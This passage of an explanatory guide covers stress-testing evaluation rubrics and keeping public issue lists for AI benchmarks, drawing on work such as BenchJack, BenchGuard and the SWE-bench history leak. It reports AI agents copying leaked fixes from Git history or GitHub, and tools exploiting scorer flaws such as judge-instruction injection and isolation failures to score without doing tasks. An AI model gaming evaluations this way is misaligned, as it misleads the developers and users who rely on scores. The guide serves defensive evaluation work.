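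A repair agent then revises the rubric. The revision passes only if the attacking response now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer confirms that the new wording catches the defect and preserves the other valid criteria. The attacker and the repair agent also see a record of earlier attacks and fixes, so that a new repair is less likely to undo an old one.

For the shop, the attacker would write a polite, complete reply with a 60-day return window. The repair would be a new criterion for checking the stated terms against the policy. This works only if the model that looks for defects has the policy, because nothing in the reply would seem wrong without it.

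Yang and colleagues measured a rubric's quality by how often it gave the better of two responses a higher score. Across nine test sets, RubricArmor averaged 77.09%, compared with 73.97% for the next-best method and 70.11% for asking a model to write a rubric. In training, its rubrics gave the best results in 13 of 15 settings. The nine sets contain prepared pairs of responses, so the gain in accuracy doesn't measure how well the finished rubrics resist a new attacker.

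A partial version of the method that looked for loopholes without writing out any responses averaged 71.69%, and one that wrote responses without trying to exploit the rubric averaged 72.80%. Neither came close to the full method. A rubric author who thinks of a possible loophole should therefore write out a full answer that exploits it and have the judge score that answer.

*Rubricon* looks for missing criteria in two ways. In negative probing, a model writes deliberately poor responses whose faults the current rubric might not cover. In completeness probing, it tries to write a good response that meets every criterion. In both cases, a reviewer sees the task and the response, but not the rubric, and lists what is wrong or missing. The rubric is hidden because someone who has just read ten criteria tends to check those ten things. Any relevant fault that the rubric doesn't cover becomes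 a new criterion.

Rubricon also removes criteria. One reason for removal is that a model acting as assessor thinks a weak or evasive answer could satisfy the criterion. Another comes from a comparison of answers by a stronger and a weaker model:

$$e(c) = \text{pass rate of the stronger model} - \text{pass rate of the weaker model}$$

Rubricon drops any criterion whose $e(c)$ is below −0.10, meaning that the weaker model passes it noticeably more often than the stronger one. However, a model that scores better overall can be worse in one respect. In the last section, for example, training made answers longer and less concise. A sensible criterion on conciseness might therefore fall below the threshold, and the rule would delete the one criterion that detects the fault. A person should review each criterion before Rubricon drops it.

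On five benchmarks, Rubricon's rankings of models' responses matched those from expert-written rubrics 9% better than the best alternative method's rankings did. On HealthBench, a model trained with Rubricon's rubrics performed 4.5% better than one trained with the strongest alternative. Agreement with experts is useful evidence, but it can't reveal an omission that the experts share.

Because each new criterion dilutes the weight of the others, the author should recalculate failure score retention after every round.

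### Step 4: Score candidates that do no work

Besides the criteria and the judge, an audit has supporting machinery, such as the program that collects answers, runs tests and adds up points. A fault in this machinery can make good criteria irrelevant. An easy first test is to submit a candidate that does nothing and see what it scores.

The shop could test an assistant that sends everyone the same courteous greeting. If four of the ten criteria cover manners and form, it meets all four. It also meets the privacy criterion, because a fixed greeting can't reveal customer data. It scores 50 out of 100 without helping any customers. That is below the pass mark of 80, but the scale for useful work starts at 50, and the shop should publish this figure beside the results. An audit of companies can similarly give the judges template policies with an invented company's name on them.

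*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends running an agent that gives empty responses on every task of a benchmark, and treats any score above zero as a flaw. This rule suits tasks that require a result, but it is too strict for criteria such as privacy, which an empty response does satisfy.

Their main contribution, BenchJack, is a language model given software tools and instructed to get the highest possible score on a benchmark without doing the tasks. It first works out how the benchmark runs and scores a candidate, then scans for eight classes of flaw, then builds an exploit and runs it. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official procedure and use only information and actions available to a model during a real test.

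BenchJack audited ten well-known benchmarks for AI agents, including SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench, WebArena (tasks on websites) and OSWorld (tasks on a desktop computer). It found 219 flaws and produced a working exploit for every benchmark. On nine of the ten, the exploit got a near-perfect score without solving any tasks. The exception, AgentBench, combines several kinds of task, and the exploit worked on only one of them.

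The table gives the missing check for each class, with a benchmark where Wang and colleagues found it.

| Class of flaw | Missing check | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The scorer restores its own test files but doesn't check for other files the candidate has added | SWE-bench Verified |
| Answers shipped with the test | Nobody confirmed that the reference answers were out of the candidate's reach | NetArena |
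| Code execution in the scorer | The scorer doesn't confirm that an answer is plain data before processing it | AgentBench |
| Instructions to the judge | Nothing separates the candidate's answer from the judge's own instructions | WebArena |
| Weak text matching | The scorer looks for the expected word but doesn't check that the answer commits to it | WebArena |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | No rule counts a crash of the scoring program as a failure | MLE-bench |
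| Trust in the candidate's output | The scorer reads a result without checking who wrote it | FrontierSWE |
| Excessive permissions | Nobody limited the candidate's access to what the task needs | AgentBench |

The defence in the first row had stopped the models in CAISI's logs from gaining anything by editing the tests, but BenchJack got around it.

A check can also exist and never run. One of the 30 yes/no questions in Wang and colleagues' checklist for benchmark developers is whether the scorer calls the validation functions it loads. Audits of organisations have the same problem when an auditor confirms that a signed training form exists but never asks an employee about the training, as with the forms at Ali Enterprises in Karachi.

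The number of flaws in a benchmark is a poor guide to how easily a candidate can game it. Most of the 219 flaws affected either a single task or every task, and one flaw that affects every task can help a cheating candidate more than dozens that affect one task each. Isolation failures and misplaced trust in the candidate's output each contributed to the main exploit on four of the ten benchmarks.

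These results measure what a determined attacker can do with the benchmark's source code. They don't show that published scores are false, and successful cheating was uncommon in CAISI's logs of ordinary tests. But a model under pressure to score well may search harder for flaws, and a developer who fixes a flaw before publication doesn't have to guess whether anyone used it.

Fixing the flaws was harder than finding them. Wang and colleagues had a coding model patch each benchmark, which stopped almost every original exploit. But when BenchJack attacked the patched versions again, its success rate fell by more than half on only four of them. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained easy to exploit. Small patches did little where the candidate and the scorer ran in the same environment, because the candidate could still interfere in other ways. Those benchmarks need to be redesigned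 so that scoring happens where the candidate can't reach it.

The four better-designed benchmarks (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro) went through three rounds of attack and repair. BenchJack's success rate ended below 10% on all four and reached zero on WebArena and OSWorld, meaning that this tool found no further exploits in those two. Claude Code powered both the attacker and the model that wrote the patches, so both may have missed the same flaws.

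A scorer that rejects everything also holds attackers to a success rate of zero, so after each repair, in this step or the previous one, the author should rescore some candidates that deserve to pass. System C is an obvious choice for the shop because it would fail if a new clause against gaming made it miss just one more criterion.

### Step 5: Decide who reviews and when to stop

A rubric's author is a poor choice to attack it alone, because they know what each criterion is supposed to mean and read that meaning into the words. The shop would do better with two other people: an employee who handles returns, who would spot a 60-day window immediately, and someone who enjoys finding loopholes, who may write better attacks but not know the policy. Whoever confirms the exploits should see attack responses mixed with ordinary ones, without labels. In the human check of PReMISE's verifier, the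 panel judged 6 of the 25 attack responses to be genuinely good, which reviewers who knew their origin might not have admitted.

Different roles also need different models. Roy and colleagues used models from three developers as attacker, judge and verifier. In RubricArmor's main experiments, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite wrote the attacks, confirmed the defects and approved the repairs, while GPT-4.1-mini graded the criteria. If Gemini couldn't detect a certain kind of error, the loop was unlikely to expose it.

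No number of failed attacks proves that a rubric is safe, but it can limit how often attacks of the same kind succeed. Suppose that 60 independent attempts all fail. If each had a probability $p$ of succeeding, the chance of that outcome would be $(1-p)^{60}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$(1-p)^{60} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 0.049$$

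If 60 attempts to game the rubric all fail, the author can say with 95% confidence that such attacks succeed less than about 5% of the time. When all $n$ attempts fail, the upper limit is roughly $3/n$. To bring it down to 1%, the author would need 299 attempts, all failing. A single success in 60 attempts raises the limit to about 7.7%.

The calculation depends on conditions that are easy to break:

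- The attempts have to be independent. Sixty rewordings of one trick provide little more evidence than the first.
- They all have to target the final version. A repair changes the rubric, so the count starts again.
- Someone has to recognise a success. PReMISE's verifier caught 16 of the 19 exploits that people identified. If the shop's verifier did no better, the 4.9% limit would rise to about 5.8%.
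- The author has to decide in advance how many rounds to run. Suppose attacks succeed 5% of the time and the author's edits between rounds change nothing. One round of 60 has a 4.6% chance of producing no successes, but ten rounds have a 38% chance of including at least one such round. An author who keeps going until a round comes out clean, and then reports only that round, has gamed the review.

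Even when all these conditions are met, the limit applies only to the kinds of attack in the sample. For example, sixty attempts to exploit the wording could all fail while the scoring program still relies on a file that the candidate can change.

The right limit depends on how the rubric will be used. A 5% success rate may be tolerable when a shop assesses three assistants once a year and someone reads the replies. It is much too high for training, because the model writes many thousands of answers and training makes the successful ones more common. Roy and colleagues similarly suggest accepting a greater loss of agreement between judges when people will use a rubric to select responses rather than just score them.

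Automated loops need a stopping rule as well. RubricArmor stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision. A round counts towards those three if the attack fails, or if it succeeds but no repair passes the tests, so the loop can end with a known loophole still unfixed. The author can then delay publication, drop the criterion or publish with the loophole. An author who publishes should put the loophole on the known-issues list from the first day, and record how many attacks of each kind the rubric faced.

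## Running a public list of known issues

Attacking a rubric before publication can reveal only the faults that someone thinks to look for. Customers, rival vendors and researchers will find more once people rely on the scores, so the rubric's owner needs a way to receive their reports, settle them and publish the results. The most detailed evidence on how to do this comes from benchmarks for AI agents, whose maintainers often keep public queues of reported faults.

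### What an entry should contain

A usable format comes from an automated tool. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, describe Auto Benchmark Audit, which has a language model inspect a benchmark's files for faults. It records each finding in five fields:

- Category: whether the fault lies in the instructions, the test environment or the evaluation.
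- Severity: 2 for a major fault that makes a task unsolvable, 1 for a minor fault that someone with enough expertise could work around, and 0 for no fault.
- Evidence: the files that support the finding.
- Claim: what is wrong and how it distorts the result.
- Suggested fix: a concrete change to the instructions, the environment or the tests.

When an entry keeps its evidence separate from its claim, a reader who disputes the claim can still check the facts. A public list also has to record what the owner did, so each entry needs a number, dates, a status, the affected versions and scores, and any interim ruling.

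The severity scale needs some adjustment to account for gaming. System A's invented return window fits neither 1 nor 2 very well, because the missing criterion made the shop's rubric too easy to pass. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar tool, BenchGuard, with four severity levels, from "low" for an edge case to "critical" for a task that is impossible or fundamentally broken. Its "high" level, for faults that change whether the evaluation gives correct results, fits System A better. But both scales mostly concern faults that make the scorer reject good work. An owner worried about gaming should also ask whether the fault could let an undeserving candidate pass, and rate it high if so.

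BenchGuard records confidence separately from severity. This is worth copying because a serious loophole nobody has reproduced should get attention before a trivial one everybody agrees on. The tool's confidence figures are the model's own estimates, which Tu and colleagues warn are not calibrated.

### From report to closure

Anyone should be able to file a report, including the candidates. The form should have fields for the rubric's version, the candidate concerned and the evidence. It also helps to separate faults that affect scores from requests for help. SWE-bench's public queue mixed the two in early 2025. Ecosyste.ms, a site that indexes software projects, lists a bug report about two particular tasks among reports of failed installations and a question about how to fill in data fields. Some reports may need to start in private, since candidates can read the list too.

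Next, someone other than the reporter tries to reproduce the fault on the stated version. A language model's output varies between runs, so the entry should include the number of attempts and how many showed the fault. If nobody can reproduce it, the entry should stay visible, marked as unreproduced, in case a later reporter has better evidence.

One complaint often contains several faults. BenchGuard's instructions include a split test, under which two concerns are separate findings if someone could fix one while the other remains. If fixing one fault would make another disappear, the list should have a single entry for both, under a companion rule called the one-fix test.

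Suppose a customer complains that System A promised 60 days for returns and still scored 100. The shop finds that no criterion covers the accuracy of return terms and that its judges never receive the returns policy. The judges need both a criterion and the policy to catch the error, but the shop can fix either fault without fixing the other, so it lists them as two entries. If a second customer reports that System A also invented free return postage, the shop adds the report to the entry for the missing criterion, because the same new criterion could cover both complaints.

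Tu and colleagues applied the split test to BixBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks. Independent experts had revised 17 of the 50 tasks in one subset, and their revisions addressed 24 separate faults. One task had three: its instructions didn't specify how to correct for differences between batches of samples, its reference solution put a gene in the wrong category, and its expected answer was wrong for a further reason. Maintainers could have closed an entry that said only "answer incorrect" after fixing any one of these faults.

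The owner then sets the severity and works out which versions and published scores the fault affects. If a full answer will take time, the owner should note on the list that the check is still under way, because readers may otherwise assume that the old scores are sound.

Judges follow an interim ruling until the next version comes out. The owner should give it a start date and specify whether it applies to results already published. The ruling should also be narrow, since the owner hasn't tested it as thoroughly as a new version. For example, a ruling that the shop will fail any assistant with "misleading" replies would add a missing criterion but leave it vague.

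Fixing a fault and closing its entry are separate stages. The owner has a fix once the revised rubric rejects the answer that exposed the fault and still accepts a candidate that deserves to pass. The entry should close only when the revised rubric is available, the affected scores carry a correction or a warning, and evaluators can easily check which version they are running. Owners can also close an entry if they decide it describes no fault, but they should give a reason that the reporter can challenge.

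### A complete entry

The shop's entry for System A might look like this, a few days after the complaint. The dates and test results are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and title | 1. No criterion checks the stated return window |
| Status | Open. Reproduced, interim ruling in force |
| Reported | 2 March, by a customer whom System A told he had 60 days to return a coat |
| Category | Evaluation (coverage gap) |
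| Severity | High. A candidate can score 100 and give customers false terms |
| Confidence | Confirmed |
| Evidence | The customer's chat log, System A's scoresheet (10 of 10) and the written policy, which allows 30 days |
| Reproduction | 4 March. An employee who did not write the rubric asked System A about returns in 20 different wordings. It gave 60 days in 17 replies and no limit in 3 |
| Claim | None of the ten criteria compares the return window in a reply with the policy, so a pass is no evidence that customers get the right one |
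| Affected versions | 1.0 |
| Affected scores | System A's pass is suspended. The shop re-read the replies of Systems B and C and found the correct window in both |
| Interim ruling | From 5 March, a candidate that gives a wrong return window cannot pass, whatever its total |
| Suggested fix | A required criterion in version 1.1: "The reply gives the return window in the written policy." It applies when a customer asks about returns |
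| Related entries | 2. Judges do not receive the returns policy |
| To close | Version 1.1 is published, System A's saved replies fail the new criterion, System C's saved replies meet it, and all three published scores state their version |

If the fix were worded "The reply contains no false return terms," an assistant could pass by avoiding the subject. The three replies with no limit suggest that System A would sometimes do this. System B passed because of a fault in the scoring rule, which needs its own entry.

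### Finding faults that nobody reports

The owner has to look for faults as well as take complaints, because a list built only from complaints will miss faults that nobody has a reason to report. For example, a vendor will probably write in if its assistant unfairly lost a point, but may not if the assistant unfairly gained one.

Automated audits reduce the work of keeping such a list. Wang and colleagues ran Auto Benchmark Audit on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It flagged a major fault in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor faults in another 15.1%. The rate of major faults ranged from 13.2% in mathematics benchmarks to 42.2% in safety benchmarks. Wang and colleagues link the high rates to complicated environments and grading. In the safety benchmarks, about half of the faults were in the evaluation, which often relied on rubrics or on language models as judges.

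These are the tool's own findings, and some are wrong. The table compares its results and BenchGuard's with human judgement. An exact match means a tool found the same fault as the human reviewers, and a partial match means it found the right area but not the precise fault.

| Test | Exact | Exact or partial |
|---|---|---|
| Auto Benchmark Audit: share of 56 major findings that reviewers confirmed | 73% | 91% |
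| The same, for 25 major findings on SWE-bench Verified, with logs of models' attempts | 92% | 96% |
| Auto Benchmark Audit: faults found, of 21 that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 repaired independently | 14 | 17 |
| Auto Benchmark Audit, one model: faults found, of 24 in BixBench | 15 | 19 |
| BenchGuard, best single model: faults found, of the same 24 | 13 | 19 |
| BenchGuard, five models combined: faults found, of the same 24 | 20 | 23 |

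The results for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, are the most convincing, because the maintainers chose their repairs without seeing the tool's findings. Logs of models' attempts also seem to help. Across eight benchmarks, the tool flagged major faults in more tasks when it could read these logs than when it saw only the task files.

Human review can miss faults that these tools catch. ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, had gone through several rounds of checking by annotators and nine subject experts, but BenchGuard found 12 defects that its authors later confirmed. In one defect, the instructions named a different data file from the one the reference solution used. Tu and colleagues suggest that authors overlook such gaps because their own way of solving the task seems obvious to them.

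The work now falls to the people who review the findings. Auditing the 50 BixBench tasks with five models took less than 12 minutes and cost under $15, but it produced 383 findings, many of them duplicates. Tu and colleagues sorted the 272 that didn't match an expert revision in under an hour. They judged 24 to be strong candidates for faults, covering five distinct problems. Publishing the raw findings would make the real faults hard to find, so a person should confirm each finding before the owner adds it to the public list.

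Faults can also show up in the results. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, look for questions on which candidates' results don't fit the rest of the test. They start from the usual practice of summing up a candidate's ability in its total score. If the total really captures everything the test reveals about ability, then the results should follow the Rasch model, a standard model in educational testing:

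$$P(x_{ij} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - z_j)}}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is 1 if candidate $i$ gets question $j$ right, $\theta_i$ is the candidate's ability and $z_j$ is the question's difficulty. Greater ability raises the chance of success on every question, so candidates who get one question right should tend to do well on the others, and no two questions should be negatively correlated. A question whose average correlation with the rest is low or negative is worth reviewing.

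Suppose 80 assistants have been scored on the shop's rubric. One criterion requires a reply to open with a set phrase. Of the 40 assistants with the highest totals, 16 meet it, compared with 36 of the other 40. The correlation between being in the top half and meeting this criterion is about −0.52, so the criterion may be rewarding assistants that recite a script.

Truong and colleagues had experts review the 50 questions their method ranked most suspicious in each of nine benchmarks. In the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 (84%) had real faults. One question, from a safety benchmark, used "bird" as slang for a woman and asked for a character based on a stereotype. Models that took the word literally wrote harmless stories about birds and scored better than models that interpreted it as slang. In a set of school mathematics problems, the scoring program marked "$7" right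 and "$7.00" wrong.

Truong and colleagues recommend using the method with results from 60 to 80 models, made by at least ten organisations, because similar models make similar mistakes. Publishing results for each question lets outsiders do the analysis. Stanford AIMS's *SWE-bench Verified*, for example, contains 67,000 results from 134 systems on the benchmark's 500 tasks. The shop has only three assistants, too few to use the method.

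A strange pattern doesn't prove a fault. When a test measures several abilities that conflict, a good question can correlate negatively with the rest. A sensible criterion for conciseness could look faulty for the same reason that Rubricon might delete it. The method also can't reveal a coverage gap, because an unwritten criterion has no results to analyse.

### The SWE-bench history leak

In September 2025, a public report on SWE-bench, issue 465 in the project's queue, showed that agents could sometimes find the answers inside the test environment. The news aggregator frontpage carried it under the headline "Top model scores may be skewed by Git history leaks in SWE-bench".

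For each SWE-bench task, the agent works on a copy of a real project as it stood before programmers fixed a bug. The copies included the project's history in Git, the system most software projects use to record changes, and that history still contained later changes. An agent that examined it could find the actual fix and copy it. Programmers normally look at past changes, but a programmer fixing the bug at the time would not have had the later ones.

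A member of the SWE-bench team explained in the public discussion that they had written code to hide the later history and believed it was sufficient. The team lacked a test to confirm that the agent could not reach anything later than the bug. Human reviewers had approved the 500 tasks in the Verified set, but SWE-bench describes their job as checking that the problem descriptions were clear, the tests correct and the tasks solvable, so their review did not cover leaks in the environment.

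The size of the effect was harder to establish than its existence. A team member said that the fault had affected a tiny fraction of agents in a tiny fraction of their runs. A critic replied that the team, in its own comment on the issue, had described only a quick preliminary search and said it had no automatic way to check old runs. The critic accepted that the effect was probably small, but the team had offered reassurance before measuring it.

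Outsiders could check for themselves because SWE-bench publishes the logs that accompany leaderboard entries. At the time, readers had to download the logs in bulk, and the team said it was building a website to make them searchable. CAISI later put successes through leaked answers at 0.1% of runs, which suggests that the team's guess was reasonable for the models CAISI had tested.

The team repaired the fault by releasing new environments without the later changes. It also said that only recent models seemed to exploit the leak, perhaps because of how developers had trained them. An issue can therefore become more severe even if the fault stays the same. An owner who rates a loophole as low severity because no candidate uses it should review that rating when new candidates arrive.

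### A listed fix that didn't reach an evaluator

Early in 2026, the company IQuestLab released IQuest-Coder-V1, a fairly small open coding model, and reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified, which would have put it ahead of leading commercial models. IQuestLab had published the logs of its test runs, and outsiders who read them found that the model had looked up later fixes in the project history. According to AiCybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, IQuestLab repeated the evaluation in the official environment and corrected the score to 76.2%.

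The correction amounts to 26 of the 500 tasks, or 5.2%. The leak may not account for all of that, because a model's score can vary slightly between runs. But 5.2% is far more than the 0.1% average in CAISI's logs, so a loophole with almost no effect on most models may have had a large effect on this one.

AiCybr also reports that the first evaluation used outdated environments that still contained the fault. If so, IQuestLab's score was inflated by a fault that SWE-bench had already repaired, about four months after the public report. The evidence for this is good but not conclusive. AiCybr is a blog that took no part in the evaluation, and it doesn't show which version IQuestLab had installed. SWE-bench's maintainers responded that they had already fixed the problem, and told evaluators to use the latest code and environments. That response and the lower score in the official environment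 both fit AiCybr's account, but a mistake in IQuestLab's own set-up could also explain them.

Evaluators can end up with an old copy of a benchmark in many ways. Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes its own collection of SWE-bench environments, which are smaller and faster to run than the originals. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that the institute runs its evaluations in environments built from an older version of the benchmark and removes the later history itself. Epoch AI knew about the fault, but an evaluator who downloaded a copy before the repair and never looked at the issue list would have had no warning.

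A listed fix therefore has no effect until evaluators adopt it. The owner can make adoption easier by giving each environment a version number and publishing a short test for the fault. In this case, the test would confirm that the copy contains no changes made after the bug report. Leaderboard operators can reject scores submitted without a version number. IQuestLab also deserves some credit for publishing its logs, because without them the 81.4% score might still stand.

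### Rulings between versions

Institutions in other fields have long had to answer questions about standards already in use. One is NIAP, the US body for security certification. When a laboratory testing a product finds that a requirement is ambiguous, or that the prescribed test can't work on a legitimate design, it sends the question to NIAP, where a team of specialists in that kind of product proposes an answer. If the answer changes the requirements or the tests, NIAP publishes it as a numbered technical decision.

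Accounting has a slower and more public process. The International Accounting Standards Board writes the IFRS standards, which govern how companies in many countries prepare their accounts. The IFRS Interpretations Committee considers questions about how to apply them. The committee's US equivalent is the Emerging Issues Task Force of the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), whose conclusions take effect only after the FASB ratifies them.

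| | NIAP technical decisions | IFRS Interpretations Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Who may file | Mainly laboratories and vendors with a product under evaluation | Anyone |
| Who decides | A technical team, with NIAP's approval | A committee of 14 voting members, subject to the Board |
| How fast | Intended to be fast enough for evaluations already under way | Months at least, since drafts are normally open for comment for 60 days or more |
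| What binds | The decision applies to evaluations against the versions it names | A formal Interpretation is mandatory. An agenda decision explains the existing standard without changing it |

The committee most often answers with an agenda decision, in which it explains that the existing standard already settles the question and declines to write anything new. The standard itself doesn't change, but companies that had read it differently are expected to change their accounts and are given reasonable time to do so. In 2021, for example, the committee explained how to treat the cost of configuring software that a company uses over the internet. Many companies had recorded this cost as an asset and had to write some of it off.

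If a shop that owns a rubric rules that "protects customer data" has always covered order histories, the wording stays the same, but an assistant that passed last month may now fail. The shop should therefore list the ruling with a date, as it would any other, even if it considers the ruling a clarification. It should also give candidates time to respond unless customers are at risk.

The speed of a ruling should depend on the kind of fault. A leaked answer needs a ruling within days, and a long consultation would add little. A dispute about what a criterion means is worth delaying for a draft ruling and a comment period, because a hasty ruling can turn one candidate's interpretation into a rule for everyone.

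NIAP's system also addresses the problem IQuestLab had. A product's security document normally lists the technical decisions for its set of requirements and gives a reason for any that don't apply, so readers can see which corrections the evaluation took into account. Published rubric scores could do the same in a line or two, such as "Version 1.0, with rulings 1 to 4."

### How lists fail

The most common failure is probably a backlog of unresolved reports. BenchGuard examined 200 tasks from ProgramBench, which asks models to rebuild programs from scratch, and reported 114 likely faults in 45 of them. Tu and colleagues say that the maintainers confirmed some and were working through the rest, but that no public decisions or corrected release followed. They therefore call the findings preliminary. In the meantime, anyone who uses ProgramBench has to guess which of the 114 are real. Automated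 audits will make the backlog worse because they can produce reports much faster than maintainers can check them.

An owner with limited time can at least set deadlines for the most serious faults. The shop might promise to try to reproduce any high-severity report within a week, and to mark the affected scores as disputed if it misses that date. Delay would then count against the scores, which gives the owner a reason to act. Publishing the age of the oldest open issue would also help. But publishing the number of closed issues would invite gaming, since the owner could raise it by rejecting reports.

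Owners also judge their own faults. The early reassurance about the SWE-bench leak may have been correct, but it came from people with an interest in the benchmark's reputation. Accounting only partly avoids this problem, because the board that wrote the standards has the last word on formal interpretations of them. But owners often admit mistakes. The ScienceAgentBench team confirmed all 12 defects that Tu and colleagues reported to them. Owners also know things that outsiders don't. In one BixBench task, the reference solution removed two samples that the instructions never mentioned. Tu and colleagues suspect that the solution's author had a sound reason and didn't notice that nobody else knew it.

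Taking decisions away from the owner would lose that knowledge. It is probably better to let the owner decide first and let someone independent reopen the case. That person needs the evidence, the number of attempts to reproduce the fault and the owner's reasons, all of which belong in the entry anyway. The shop could ask another retailer to fill this role, but not the vendor of one of the assistants.

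Candidates who file reports benefit whenever the owner loosens a criterion, so an owner who answers complaints one at a time may slowly make the rubric easier, even if each decision looks fair on its own. Before accepting a change, the owner should test the revised rubric against the attacks saved from the pre-publication review to see whether the change reopens an old loophole.

Finally, owners can end up listing a fault instead of fixing it. After writing "known issue, fix planned", an owner may feel they have done enough, while the faulty criterion keeps producing scores. People who see only the leaderboard never learn about the fault. A warning beside the score is better than one on a separate page, and an interim ruling is better than a warning. Some faults are too widespread for either to be enough, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*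 (2026) recommends moving to a different benchmark.

### Whether lists reduce gaming

No controlled study seems to have tested whether a public list of known issues reduces gaming. The available evidence is about repairs and doesn't separate the effect of repairing a fault from the effect of listing it.

Two companies have measured what happens when an evaluator closes the kind of leak that affected SWE-bench. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, reran two related benchmarks, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, with the project history removed and internet access mostly blocked. It describes a growing gap between these results and scores from the standard set-up. Because Cursor changed two things at once, the gap can't be attributed to the history alone. Some of it could also come from agents losing tools they would use honestly. Cursor acknowledges this drawback and says it prefers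 tests built from private code, which don't need such tight restrictions.

Superconductor, which runs its own coding benchmark, found 49 contaminated solutions in its results. In 12 of them, the agent had gone beyond the local history and searched GitHub for the original fix. Ten of the 12 came from Grok 4.5. Superconductor then added a step that cleans the project before the agent starts. It found no leaked fixes in later runs, and its leaderboard changed. This is encouraging, but the comparison had no control group, and the company was evaluating its own change. A search for leaked fixes would also miss any new kind of cheating that had replaced the old one.

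Both companies sell products to programmers, so independent replication would be valuable. Even if replicated, the results would show only that closing a loophole stops people or models from using it. A public list could help by getting faults fixed sooner and prompting evaluators to update, but it could also help candidates find faults to exploit.

Someone who maintains many similar rubrics could fairly test the effects of publishing faults. They would confirm a set of faults, then choose at random which to publish immediately and which to handle privately, with the same repair deadline for both groups. Comparing how often candidates exploited each group before the repair would measure the harm of publishing, and comparing how many evaluators adopted each fix afterwards would measure the benefit. The maintainer would have to exclude faults that could hurt someone during the experiment.

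## Deciding how much of the rubric and the issue list to publish

Customers can learn from the shop's entry on System A not to trust the system's perfect score, but the next vendor can learn from the same entry that no criterion covers the return window. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a textbook on measuring AI, describes this as a fundamental tension between making a benchmark public enough for wide adoption and keeping it private enough to resist gaming.

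An owner can decide separately about each part of the rubric and the issue list. It could publish the criteria and keep the test questions private, or publish both and hold back an open issue for two weeks. Economists and computer scientists have modelled several of these choices and reach different answers, mostly because they start from different assumptions.

### When a public scoring rule encourages real work

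Secrecy is unnecessary if the best way to score well under a published rule is to do the real work. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, work out when such a rule exists. In their model, a candidate divides a fixed amount of effort among several activities, and the evaluator sees only the results.

Their example is a student whose grade combines a test and homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework. Dishonesty is the faster way to raise either mark. But to match one hour of studying, the student needs 40 minutes of cheating and another 40 of copying, which is 80 minutes in all. The teacher can therefore choose weights that make studying the best option. In general, this is possible when

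$$\frac{s_T}{c_T} + \frac{s_W}{c_W} \ge 1$$

where $s_T$ and $s_W$ are the points an hour of studying adds to the test and the homework, $c_T$ is what an hour of cheating adds to the test, and $c_W$ is what an hour of copying adds to the homework.

The weights still matter. If marks rise in proportion to effort, the test must count for between a third and two thirds of the grade for the student to choose studying. At 70%, an hour of cheating adds 2.1 points to the final grade and an hour of studying adds only 2, so the student cheats. If studying added 1 point to each mark, the sum would be 2/3 and no weights would work. A more elaborate formula wouldn't help, because Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that whenever a rule that never penalises better marks can encourage the intended effort, a weighted sum can too.

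For the shop, connecting the assistant to the written policy is the equivalent of studying, because it improves many answers at once. A vendor could instead write a script for each criterion, but even if each script takes little work, the connection can be the better choice when enough criteria depend on it. Changing the weights, however, still doesn't reduce System A's coverage gap.

The model also assumes that candidates always want a higher score and know the rule. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) studies candidates who only want to pass and may not fully understand how the evaluator decides. With a pass mark of 80, a vendor whose assistant already scores 80 may see no reason to improve it.

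### Hiding the weights

In 1830 Jeremy Bentham argued that civil service candidates would study every part of a subject if they couldn't predict which part the examiners would test. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) examines when this reasoning holds.

In the model, an employer wants a worker to put balanced effort into two tasks. The worker finds one task easier, and only he knows which. If the employer publishes the weights on the two tasks, the worker tends to do only the easier one. Letting the worker choose from a menu of published contracts doesn't solve this, because no such menu gets both types of worker to do some of each task.

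The alternative is for the employer to announce two payment formulas, each favouring a different task, and pick one at random. The worker knows both formulas and the odds, but has to do the work before learning which formula applies. If he dislikes risk, he will hedge by doing some of both. When each formula pays for only one task, the gap between his efforts is

$$e_{\text{easy}} - e_{\text{hard}} = \frac{\ln \lambda}{r\beta}$$

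as long as he does some of each. Here $\lambda$ is how many times more costly the harder task is for him, $r$ is his aversion to risk, and $\beta$ is the pay per unit of measured work. Doubling the pay halves the gap. If he barely minds risk, he drops the harder task altogether.

The employer must pay the worker more to accept the uncertainty. Ederer and colleagues show that hiding the weights can be worthwhile only if the worker knows something about his own costs that the employer doesn't, he is sufficiently averse to risk, and the employer cares enough about balance. Even when all three conditions hold, publishing the weights may still be better.

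The second condition is doubtful for many audits. A small vendor with a single product might hedge, but a large company that enters dozens of audits can concentrate on the criteria that are easiest to meet and accept an occasional bad draw. Where the conditions do seem to hold, the owner can publish every criterion and both sets of weights, draw lots to choose between the sets after the candidates submit, and then publish the result.

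Hiding the weights helps less when a criterion is badly defined. Ederer and colleagues cite the U.S. News ranking of law schools, which published its weights, including 20% for success in placing graduates in jobs. Some schools created make-work jobs for their own graduates to raise their placement scores. Such jobs would help a school under any positive weight, so defining employment more strictly seems a better remedy than keeping the formula secret.

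### Announcing what the test will cover

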